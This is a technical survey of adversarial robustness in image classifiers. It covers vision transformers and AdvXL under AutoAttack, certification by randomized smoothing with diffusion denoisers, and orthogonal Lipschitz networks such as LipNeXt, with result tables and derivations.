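*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reported that standard vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare every patch with every other, can be more robust than WideResNets. The transformers were trained on the 50 million synthetic images behind the early-2023 CIFAR-10 record. WideResNets held every CIFAR-10 record after 2018, and researchers had widely thought that vision transformers needed too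 much data to compete.

| Network | Parameters | Training epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, early-2023 record | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

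An epoch here means 50,000 images, so the training in the last row amounts to 500 million images, as many as for the 73.71% model. (One table in the paper gives the score as 74.94%.) The larger transformer scored 0.86 points higher than the smaller one at equal training length, and tripling the smaller one's training added 1.21 points. Using the larger transformer and training it for even longer added 3.66 points.

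The transformer beat the 73.71% model by more than a percentage point with fewer parameters and a sixth as many distinct synthetic images, which were of slightly lower quality. The fitted formula predicts only about 73% for a WideResNet of the same size, even under the easier PGD test and with every image new. The constants in the scaling law are therefore specific to the architecture, and the estimate of 10^30 operations probably is too. The transformer's result is still far below the predicted ceiling, and we can't tell from it whether transformers have a higher one.

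Synthetic data mattered far more than the change of architecture. In a shorter test of the smaller transformer, accuracy under PGD was 56.85% after training on real images alone and 73.77% with a mixture containing 90% synthetic images. Wu and colleagues also replaced the usual optimiser, the algorithm that updates the network's weights. The new one only raised a small WideResNet's score from 67.31% to 67.42%, so it is unlikely to explain the transformers' lead.

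On CIFAR-100, the larger transformer had a robust accuracy of 44.07%, compared with 42.66% for the leader on RobustBench. Its clean accuracy was 82.45%, seven points higher than the leader's. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 86.06%, compared with 84.97%.

The April 2026 copy of RobustBench does not list these transformers. This is evidence that the CIFAR-10 table was no longer fully up to date, because at least one published method had passed 73.71% without being added. The claim for the transformers is more credible than those for MeanSparse or Wang's module, because the transformers are ordinary adversarially trained networks, on which AutoAttack has been reliable. An independent re-test would still be useful.

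### AdvXL on ImageNet

The largest gain from scale came on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues described AdvXL, a method for adversarially training much larger networks on web images, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (CVPR 2024). Their biggest model was a vision transformer with about one billion parameters, five times as many as the previous best ImageNet models. They trained it on DataComp-1B, a dataset of about 1.3 billion captioned images.

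Ordinary adversarial training at this scale would have required too much computation, so they split it into two stages. In the long first stage, they trained the network on small, blurry images with weak attacks. For most experiments, they shrank the images from 224 by 224 pixels to 112 by 112, which cuts the computation per image to a quarter, and used a single attack step. The much shorter second stage used full-size images and three attack steps.

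In a trial with a small transformer, the second stage raised robust accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%, a large gain for the compute it used. Training on full-size images throughout would have given 54.5%, but with about four times the compute of the first stage. The billion-parameter model trained on 5.12 billion image views at 84 by 84 pixels in the first stage, then on 38.4 million at full size and 6.4 million at a slightly higher resolution.

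Wang and colleagues trained their image network on captions because web images don't come with ImageNet's 1,000 labels. They used a text encoder from CLIP, a type of model that matches pictures with captions, to turn each caption into a list of numbers. The image network learns to produce a matching list even when an attacker has altered the picture.

The final model kept 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%. The test used the same perturbation limit (ε = 4/255) and number of ImageNet images (5,000) as RobustBench, so the score is directly comparable with earlier records. The highest of those was 59.6%, from the Swin-L model, while the best model from Singh and colleagues reached 59.4%. AdvXL improved the record by 11.4 points, using about twelve times the training computation of the Swin-L model. Its score can't be compared with CIFAR-10 scores, which use a larger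 limit.

Smaller trials help separate the effects of model size, data and training length. The scores below are for a 20-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are transformers, listed from smallest to largest.

| Network | Largest image collection | First-stage image views | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 256 million | 52.5% |
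| ViT-L | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 256 million | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 256 million | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 256 million | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 789 million | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 789 million | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M, 400 million | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

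Going from ViT-L to ViT-H gained 0.2 points with only the standard ImageNet images, but 2.2 points with ten times as many distinct images and longer training. More varied images also improved ViT-L by 1.4 points when the total number of image views in training stayed the same. Larger networks need more data to benefit much from their size, which fits the CIFAR-10 finding that size and data should grow together.

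Wang and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau. This doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 ceiling, because they didn't fit a limit and nobody has counted how many ImageNet images no longer match their labels after an attack. Much of AdvXL's gain may also have come from catching up with CIFAR-10 research. The CIFAR-10 record holders of 2023 already had 1,000 synthetic images for every real one, while the best ImageNet models were still trained on the original 1.3 million images.

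Although the model was trained only against ℓ∞ changes, it also kept 70.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 2, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier ℓ∞-trained model. This is a modest step towards the defences against unforeseen attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues had asked for, since the ℓ2 changes are still small and bounded.

The leaderboard omits AdvXL, but the Santa Cruz group released the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as UCSC-VLAA's *AdvXL-ViT-g14*. Anyone with the hardware can therefore test whether a stronger attack lowers the 71.0% figure.

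### Size without adversarial training

All the gains so far came from networks trained against an attacker. A separate claim is that large networks become robust simply by learning from a larger number of ordinary images, and the evidence for it is of a different kind.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 existing vision models, each trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered pictures in six ways, including colour and brightness shifts, semi-transparent geometric masks and pasted-in objects. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the change.

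On average, attack success rates were 3.2 percentage points lower for models with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower for models with ten times as many parameters. But large models usually have large training sets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the benefit of data fell to 0.46 points, while the benefit of size fell only to 12.5. The quality of the data may matter more than the amount. The largest version of DINOv2, a model trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did no better.

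These comparisons involve 36 models that differ in many other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of size. More importantly, the colour shifts were random and the masks followed fixed patterns, so none of the changes was optimised against the model under test. A model can do well on such pictures and still fail on almost every image when an attacker uses its gradients to choose the changes. RobustBench includes one ordinarily trained WideResNet for comparison, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

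That network has only about 36 million parameters, so its results don't show what happens at a billion. Zimmerli and colleagues left gradient-based attacks to future work, and neither the AdvXL experiments nor the CIFAR studies tested a large model that had not been adversarially trained. It would be simple enough to run the missing experiment, AutoAttack at 4/255 on the largest DINOv2 model, and compare the result with AdvXL's 71.0%.

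Ordinary pretraining can still be a useful starting point, and Singh and colleagues began adversarial training from networks already trained on unaltered images. There is good evidence that larger image classifiers are more robust when they are trained adversarially on enough varied data. The gains from size have been slow on CIFAR-10 and, so far, faster on ImageNet. For larger models with ordinary pretraining alone, the evidence is limited to resistance to fixed or random changes, and the claim that size protects them against a determined attacker remains unsupported.

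## Randomized smoothing with diffusion denoisers

Unlike the attack-based scores discussed so far, randomized smoothing gives a lower bound on robustness. For each image, it produces either no guarantee or a radius within which no attack can change the classifier's answer. Methods that give exact guarantees have scaled poorly to large networks, so smoothing is the main way to certify ImageNet classifiers. The share of ImageNet test images that researchers could certify at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 rose from 49% in 2019 to 77% in 2023. Most of that gain came from using existing classifiers built for ordinary image recognition.

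### How the certificate works

Smoothing turns an existing network, the base classifier, into a new classifier. It runs the base classifier on many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the formula for the radius that later work relies on. Their procedure has four steps:

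1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image by adding a random value to each of its numbers. The values come from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with standard deviation σ. The class that the base classifier picks most often becomes the candidate.
2. Make a fresh and much larger set of noisy copies, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and count how often the base classifier picks the candidate.
3. From the count, compute p, a lower bound on the probability that the base classifier picks the candidate for a random noisy copy. The bound may be wrong with a small probability α, usually 0.001.
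4. If p is above one half, report the candidate and a certified radius R. Otherwise abstain.

The radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The formula assumes the worst about the remaining votes, that they all go to a single rival class. If p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the strongest rival, the general version is R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

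The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the attacked image. If the attacker's change δ is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily, and the votes can't differ much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case. Among all base classifiers that pick the candidate with probability p around the original image, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability of picking the candidate falls to

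Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the change. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a change of size 0.5 could lower the candidate's share from 90% to 61%, and a change of 0.64 could lower it to 50%. The argument needs no assumption about the base classifier, so it applies to a network of any size or design. It also can't be improved using p alone, because the flat-boundary classifier really does change its answer at that distance.

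Suppose that σ is 0.5, and all 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer. The true probability could still be slightly below one. The lower bound is 0.001^(1/10,000), or about 0.9993, Φ⁻¹ of that is about 3.2, and the radius is about 1.6. More samples raise it only slowly, even in this ideal case:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound p | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
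| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Extra samples help even less when the vote is split. If the classifier gives the same answer for 9,000 of 10,000 copies, the radius is about 0.61. If the true share is 90%, unlimited sampling would raise the radius only to 0.64.

Certifying much larger radii requires more noise, which also hides more of the picture. With 10,000 copies, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 3.2 for σ = 1.0.

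### Why the classifier must cope with noise

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, a typical number in the image moves by more than 100 of its 255 levels. An ImageNet picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 194, roughly 120 times the largest radius certifiable from 10,000 noisy copies.

An ordinary classifier is not trained on noisy images and often misclassifies them. Any certificate from smoothing it would still be valid, but the method would certify wrong answers or, more often, nothing. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifier, a ResNet-50, on noisy images. They certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.0.

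Training a classifier on noisy images must be repeated for every noise level, and it prevents using the best available classifiers as they are. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a noise-removing network in front of an ordinary classifier. The certificate still holds because the two networks together count as the base classifier. But the custom denoisers were not good enough, and the method certified only 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

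### An image generator as the denoiser

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, so their developers have already trained them to remove Gaussian noise. During training, the model sees images of the form

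√a · image + √(1 − a) · noise

where a shrinks as the step number grows. Smoothing produces images of the form image + σ · noise. The two forms match once the noisy image is multiplied by √a, provided that σ² = (1 − a)/a. The diffusion model uses pixel values from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1, which doubles σ. For σ = 0.5 the doubled value is 1, so a is one half. The method then finds the step with that value of a, runs the denoiser once, and passes the result to the classifier.

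Running the denoiser once works better than the usual step-by-step generation. Each step adds a little noise, which destroys information about the original image, and the model replaces it with details that weren't in the original. Carlini and colleagues show cases where the result is a sharp picture of something else. A single pass produces a blurry picture that is more faithful to the original.

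They also tested why a generator removes noise better than a denoiser built for the purpose. On CIFAR-10, they trained diffusion models on different ranges of noise and measured how well an ordinary classifier recognised the denoised images. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only on that noise level, 68.1% with one trained on three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range used for generation. The denoiser evidently learns something useful about images from training on other noise levels.

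For ImageNet, they used a 552-million-parameter diffusion model and BEiT large, a 305-million-parameter classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy, without training either further. The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each, beside the best earlier result in their comparison.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy at that σ | Certified accuracy | Best earlier result |
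|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 77.1% | 38.1% | 39.8% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 60.0% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 60.0% | 13.1% | 23.4% |

The 14-point improvement at a radius of 0.5 is large, but it disappears at larger radii. In Carlini and colleagues' own results, an earlier ensemble method was slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0, although they wrote that their method beat every earlier defence up to a radius of 2. Heavy noise leaves so little of the picture that the denoiser tends to generate content that was not in the original, and the classifier then labels that content instead.

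For each radius, the table gives the best result from three noise levels, so no single classifier achieves all the results. This is standard practice in the field, but a user has to choose one σ and accept a lower score at some radii. For example, the classifier with σ = 0.25 certifies nothing at a radius of 1.0, because its limit is 0.8.

### Correcting the denoiser's errors

*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made the classifier more tolerant of imperfect denoising. After removing the noise from each copy, it makes up to 21 versions of the result, each with a small amount of new noise, and averages the classifier's confidence over them. The classifier was trained on noisy images, so it handles this noise well. With BEiT large, the method certified 77.2% of 500 ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 53.0% at 1.5. The extra classifier runs take less time than denoising. With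 a ResNet-50, going from one version to 21 raised the time per image from 564 to 776 seconds.

The result at radius 1.5 depends on the number of samples. When Zhang and colleagues limited the method to 10,000 classifier runs, using five versions of each of 2,000 denoised copies, certified accuracy was 75.6% at radius 0.5 but 40.1% at 1.5. The radius formula explains much of the difference. With 2,000 votes, even a unanimous vote at σ = 0.5 certifies a radius of only 1.35, so reaching 1.5 requires the higher noise level.

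*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusted the random noise to make the denoised image as misleading as possible, then fine-tuned the classifier on that image, much as in adversarial training. With an 87-million-parameter classifier, this gave a certified accuracy of 74% at radius 0.5 and 56% at radius 1.5, compared with 68% and 49% for fine-tuning on images denoised from ordinary random noise.

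### Choosing the noise for each image

Some images remain recognisable under heavy noise, while others need light noise, so using one noise level σ for every image loses accuracy. But a method can't simply pick the best σ for each image, because the usual proof assumes that σ stays the same, and an attacker's change to the image might alter the choice.

Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, tried noise levels from highest to lowest and stopped at the first confident answer. To certify that answer, they also had to show that no small change to the image would make the classifier confident in a different class at a higher noise level. They also fine-tuned the diffusion model to produce varied images, rather than the same wrong object, when it could not recover the original. In one test, the two changes together raised accuracy on unaltered images from 30.6% to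 72.5%, but certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 rose only from 12.6% to 14.1%.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) offers a more flexible solution. It proves that σ may vary between images as long as it is constant within the certified region around each one. One smoothed classifier picks σ from a fixed list, and a second classifies the image with that σ. Each gives a certified radius, and the smaller one applies to the final answer. The chance of error is at most the sum of the two error probabilities, so each classifier is allowed half of the usual 0.001. The paper reports gains on ImageNet of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 over earlier methods that adapt the noise, with about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

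### The best ImageNet results and where the gains came from

The next table also includes a faster method that combines the denoiser and classifier in one network, from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025). All figures are certified accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Images tested | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
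| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | – | 13.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 500 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 31.4 | 24.8 |
| Lei and colleagues, largest network | 500 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | 25.0 | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 38 | 29 |

DiffSmooth leads at 0.5, and Hedayatnia and colleagues lead at 1.0 and above. But a score from 100 images has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so most of their lead could be due to chance. DiffSmooth's figures, which date from 2023, are safer to rely on.

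Zhang and colleagues' experiments make it possible to separate the effects of the classifier and the denoiser. These are certified accuracies at a radius of 0.5:

| Classifier | Trained on noise, no denoiser | Ordinary classifier behind the diffusion model | DiffSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 48.6% | 49.0% | 57.8% |
| BEiT large | 70.2% | 71.1% | 77.2% |

(The DiffSmooth column uses classifiers with simple noise training. A ResNet-50 that had also gone through adversarial training reached 59.2%.)

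Replacing ResNet-50 with BEiT large adds about 20 points in every column, while using the diffusion model instead of training on noise adds less than one. The rise from 49% to 71% therefore came almost entirely from a better classifier, trained for ordinary recognition on a larger image collection. DiffSmooth added another six points. Lei and colleagues also found that the result depends on the classifier. When they reran the method of Carlini and colleagues with a classifier of 81.35% clean accuracy, it certified 61.0% of images at a radius of 0.5, ten points fewer than with BEiT large.

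The diffusion model mainly helped by making noise training unnecessary. It was also a much better denoiser than the custom networks of 2020, with 49.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 33%. ImageNet results have gained little from later progress in image generation because researchers kept using the same 2021 denoiser. Hedayatnia and colleagues used it, as did *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which guides the denoising over several steps.

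Better denoising could still help at high noise levels. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, Carlini and colleagues tried a multi-step method that adds no fresh noise, and an ordinary WideResNet's accuracy on the denoised images rose from 35.8% to 53.8%. The method needed 35 denoiser runs per noisy copy instead of one, so certification would take far more computation.

Certified accuracy remains well below accuracy measured under attack at the same perturbation limit. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the best RobustBench model has 84.97% accuracy under attack, while DiffSmooth has a certified accuracy of 65.6%. On ImageNet at a limit of 2, AdvXL had 70.4% accuracy under attack, while the best certified accuracy is about 40%. These figures come from different networks, so they are not upper and lower bounds on a single network's robust accuracy. Part of the gap is the accuracy that smoothed classifiers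 lose to noise, and part may be weaknesses in the other networks that no attack has yet found.

### Computing cost, abstentions and errors

The denoiser and the classifier must both run on every noisy copy. For 10,000 copies of one ImageNet picture, Zhang and colleagues measured 553 seconds for denoising and 11 seconds for classifying with a ResNet-50. On different hardware, Lei and colleagues measured just under four minutes for the method of Carlini and colleagues, and 52 minutes for a variant that denoises in several steps and repeats the process five times. Their combined network took six seconds and certified 62.6% at a radius of 0.5, slightly more than the 61.0% they got from the slower method with a classifier of similar size.

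Even without a denoiser, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). The paper proposes training a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, then calibrating its predictions once on a sample of images. This kind of calibration usually guarantees a low error rate on average over similar images, which is weaker than a separate guarantee for each image.

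*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. The method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a simplified, locally linear version of the network. Its high scores on CIFAR-10, such as 82.0% at a radius of 1.0, use an ℓ1 radius, which limits the sum of the sizes of the individual changes. An ℓ1 radius of 1.0 allows the attacker much less change than an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, so these scores are not comparable with the ℓ2 scores above.

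A system that needs only an answer, without a certified radius, can use fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture but abstained on 12% of images. The abstention rate fell to 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. The certificate protects against wrong answers but not against abstentions, which an attacker may be able to cause by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied.

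The guarantee is also probabilistic. At α = 0.001, a set of 1,000 certified images would contain at most one false certificate on average. This is a minor weakness, because lowering α reduces the certified radius only slightly. In the example with 10,000 unanimous votes, reducing α to one in a million shrinks the radius from 1.60 to 1.50.

Mistakes in calculating the radius are a more practical concern. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) examines the released code of AuditVotes, a smoothing method that discards low-confidence votes before counting. The code uses the winner's share of the remaining votes in the radius formula, but the proof is about the winner's share of all noisy copies.

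In an invented example, the method keeps 6,000 of 10,000 votes, and 5,700 of those are for "dog". Ignoring sampling error, the 95% share gives a radius of 0.82 at σ = 0.5. The general formula supports a radius of only 0.51, using 57% for "dog" and at most 3% for any rival. A stronger attack can't invalidate a correct certificate, but the code that computes the certificate still needs to be checked for errors.

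### Converting ℓ2 radii to ℓ∞

The ImageNet leaderboard uses ℓ∞ attacks, so comparing it with these certificates requires a conversion. If all d numbers in an image change by t, the ℓ2 size of the change is t√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore covers every ℓ∞ change up to

r / √d

For ImageNet, √150,528 is about 388, so a radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ change of 0.0013, or about 0.33/255. That is a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Changing every pixel value by one step has an ℓ2 size of 1.52, which a certificate of 1.5 would narrowly fail to cover.

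The leaderboard's ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the results above. With 10,000 copies, certifying that radius would require a σ of at least 1.9, nearly double the highest noise level in these experiments. An image may be robust to ℓ∞ changes well beyond those its ℓ2 certificate covers, but the certificate does not prove this.

Cohen and colleagues pointed out that larger images can tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and averaging them cancels some of the noise. Shrinking an image from 224 to 56 pixels a side averages 16 pixels into one, which cuts the noise to a quarter. In principle, σ and the certified radius could therefore grow with resolution, but researchers have mostly used the same three noise levels for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10. Theorems about smoothing in high dimensions set further limits.

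The conversion is less severe for CIFAR-10, whose images have only 3,072 values. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ change of 2.3/255, and the RobustBench leaderboard's limit of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. DiffSmooth certified 27.0% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 1.75, which also certifies them against every ℓ∞ attack within 8/255. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy at that limit, but only against the attacks that researchers have tried.

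## Networks with built-in guarantees: Lipschitz and interval bounds

Randomized smoothing has to classify thousands of noisy copies of an image to certify it. Researchers have also built networks whose sensitivity has a known limit, so a single run both classifies the image and gives a certified radius. The largest of these have two billion parameters and certify 41.2% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 22.4% at a radius of 1. For ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy is 41.78%, reached in 2023.

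### How a gap between scores becomes a radius

A function F has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. In a classifier, F(x) is the list of class scores, so L limits how far the scores can move when the image changes by a given amount.

To change the answer, an attacker has to close the gap M between the top score and the runner-up. A change δ moves the list of scores by an ℓ2 distance of at most L‖δ‖. The attacker closes the gap fastest by splitting that movement equally, lowering the top score by L‖δ‖/√2 and raising its rival by the same amount. The gap then shrinks by √2 · L‖δ‖, so the answer can't change as long as ‖δ‖ is below

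R = M / (√2 · L)

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives "cat" a score of 2.1 and "dog" a score of 1.4. The gap is 0.7, so the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.495. Omitting the √2 would give a radius of 0.7, which is too large because a change of length 0.5 could lower "cat" to 1.746 and raise "dog" to 1.754. The √2 is unnecessary only if L is the Lipschitz constant for the difference between two scores, which already includes it.

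A large gap guarantees little robustness unless L is known and small. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a gap of 10.2, but the gap falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

### Why these networks use orthogonal layers

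Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is intractable, but the constant of a single layer is easy to find. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove the standard upper bound for the whole network, the product of its layers' constants. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6.

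The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far too high, because it assumes that every layer stretches the same direction the most. For example, if one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the pair leaves every input unchanged. The pair's true constant is 1, but the product of the two layers' constants is 4. With ten such pairs, the product exceeds a million, and the certified radius would be a million times too small.

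Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, so it rotates or reflects its input without changing any distance. Each orthogonal layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, as does any stack of them, which makes the product bound exact. Layers that shrink distances would also keep the product at or below 1, but repeated shrinking would leave small gaps between scores and therefore small certified radii. Designers tend to replace ReLU, the usual activation, because it can also shrink distances by setting negative values to zero. A common substitute is MaxMin, which sorts values in pairs and discards nothing.

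Keeping the layers orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation. An ordinary update adds a small correction to the weight matrix, which makes it no longer orthogonal. A penalty in the training loss can keep the matrix only approximately orthogonal. Most researchers therefore trained unrestricted parameters and used a formula to convert them into an orthogonal matrix. This requires evaluating the formula and computing gradients through it in every layer at every training step. Convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in the image, are even harder to make orthogonal. Many methods take a Fourier transform of the filter and make a separate matrix of complex numbers orthogonal for each spatial frequency.

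Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, reduced the cost with the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where V is a tall, narrow matrix of free parameters. W reverses the directions that V spans and leaves the others alone, so it is orthogonal for any V with independent columns. An earlier method, LOT, had to approximate a matrix square root over many steps, and its developers recommended slow 64-bit arithmetic. The new formula needs no such approximation. But the resulting network, BRONet, still needs Fourier transforms, and its ImageNet version has only 86 million parameters.

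### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, removed both the conversion formula and the convolutions. Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, and their gains levelled off quickly as they grew. LipNeXt has up to two billion parameters. An earlier network, SLL, had already reached 1.1 billion on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, but it certified 23.2% of images at a radius of 36/255, while a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certified 32.0%.

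**Updating the weights.** The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices. Hu and colleagues move along this surface instead of stepping off it and coming back. They convert the gradient into a skew-symmetric matrix A, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, and update the weights by multiplication:

new W = W · exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse. So exp(A) is orthogonal, and multiplying two orthogonal matrices gives another one.

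Computing the full series would be slow, but large networks train in small steps, so A is small and the first few terms are enough. The method stops at A² for the smallest updates and at A⁴ for larger ones, and it computes the full exponential only if the norm of A is 1 or more. For a rotation of two degrees, stopping at A² changes lengths by about two parts in ten million. These errors add up over many steps, so at the end of each epoch the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without that correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%. A second stabiliser, which regularly moves the weights halfway back along their recent path, had a similar effect.

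Inside the network, an image is a grid of positions, each holding a list of numbers called channels. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix mixes the channels at each position, but the network also has to combine information from neighbouring positions. LipNeXt does this with shifts instead of convolutions. It slides one sixteenth of the channels one step left, and equal shares right, up and down. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. The shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves every distance. Each block of the network multiplies by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts, and multiplies by Rᵀ, so that different mixtures of channels move in different blocks. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, which cannot increase a distance.

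A theorem supports replacing convolutions with shifts. A depthwise convolution filters each channel separately. Hu and colleagues state that, with wrap-around edges, it preserves all distances if and only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the channel and may flip its sign.

The "if" half is immediate. For the "only if" half, suppose a filter on a single row of pixels has outermost non-zero entries a and b, s pixels apart. Two input images with one bright pixel each, also s pixels apart, don't overlap, so their inner product is zero. A linear operation that preserves distances must keep it at zero. But the outputs overlap at exactly one pixel, where their product is a times b, which isn't zero. A filter with two or more non-zero entries therefore cannot preserve distances, and the same argument works in two dimensions.

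This argument requires an image about twice as wide as the filter, a condition the published statement omits. On a wrap-around row of three pixels, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves distances, even though it isn't a shift. The published proof has a gap because it relies on two conditions that this filter also satisfies. The mistake doesn't affect LipNeXt's guarantee, which requires only that shifts preserve distances. The theorem applies only to depthwise convolutions. BRONet's convolutions mix channels and positions together and can be orthogonal without being shifts.

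Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6% without the shifts, and to 67.4% when every channel was shifted, perhaps because the network then lost information about where features had been.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Research on Lipschitz networks uses small ℓ2 radii. In decimals, 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 are 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. These are the CIFAR-10 scores in per cent:

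| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
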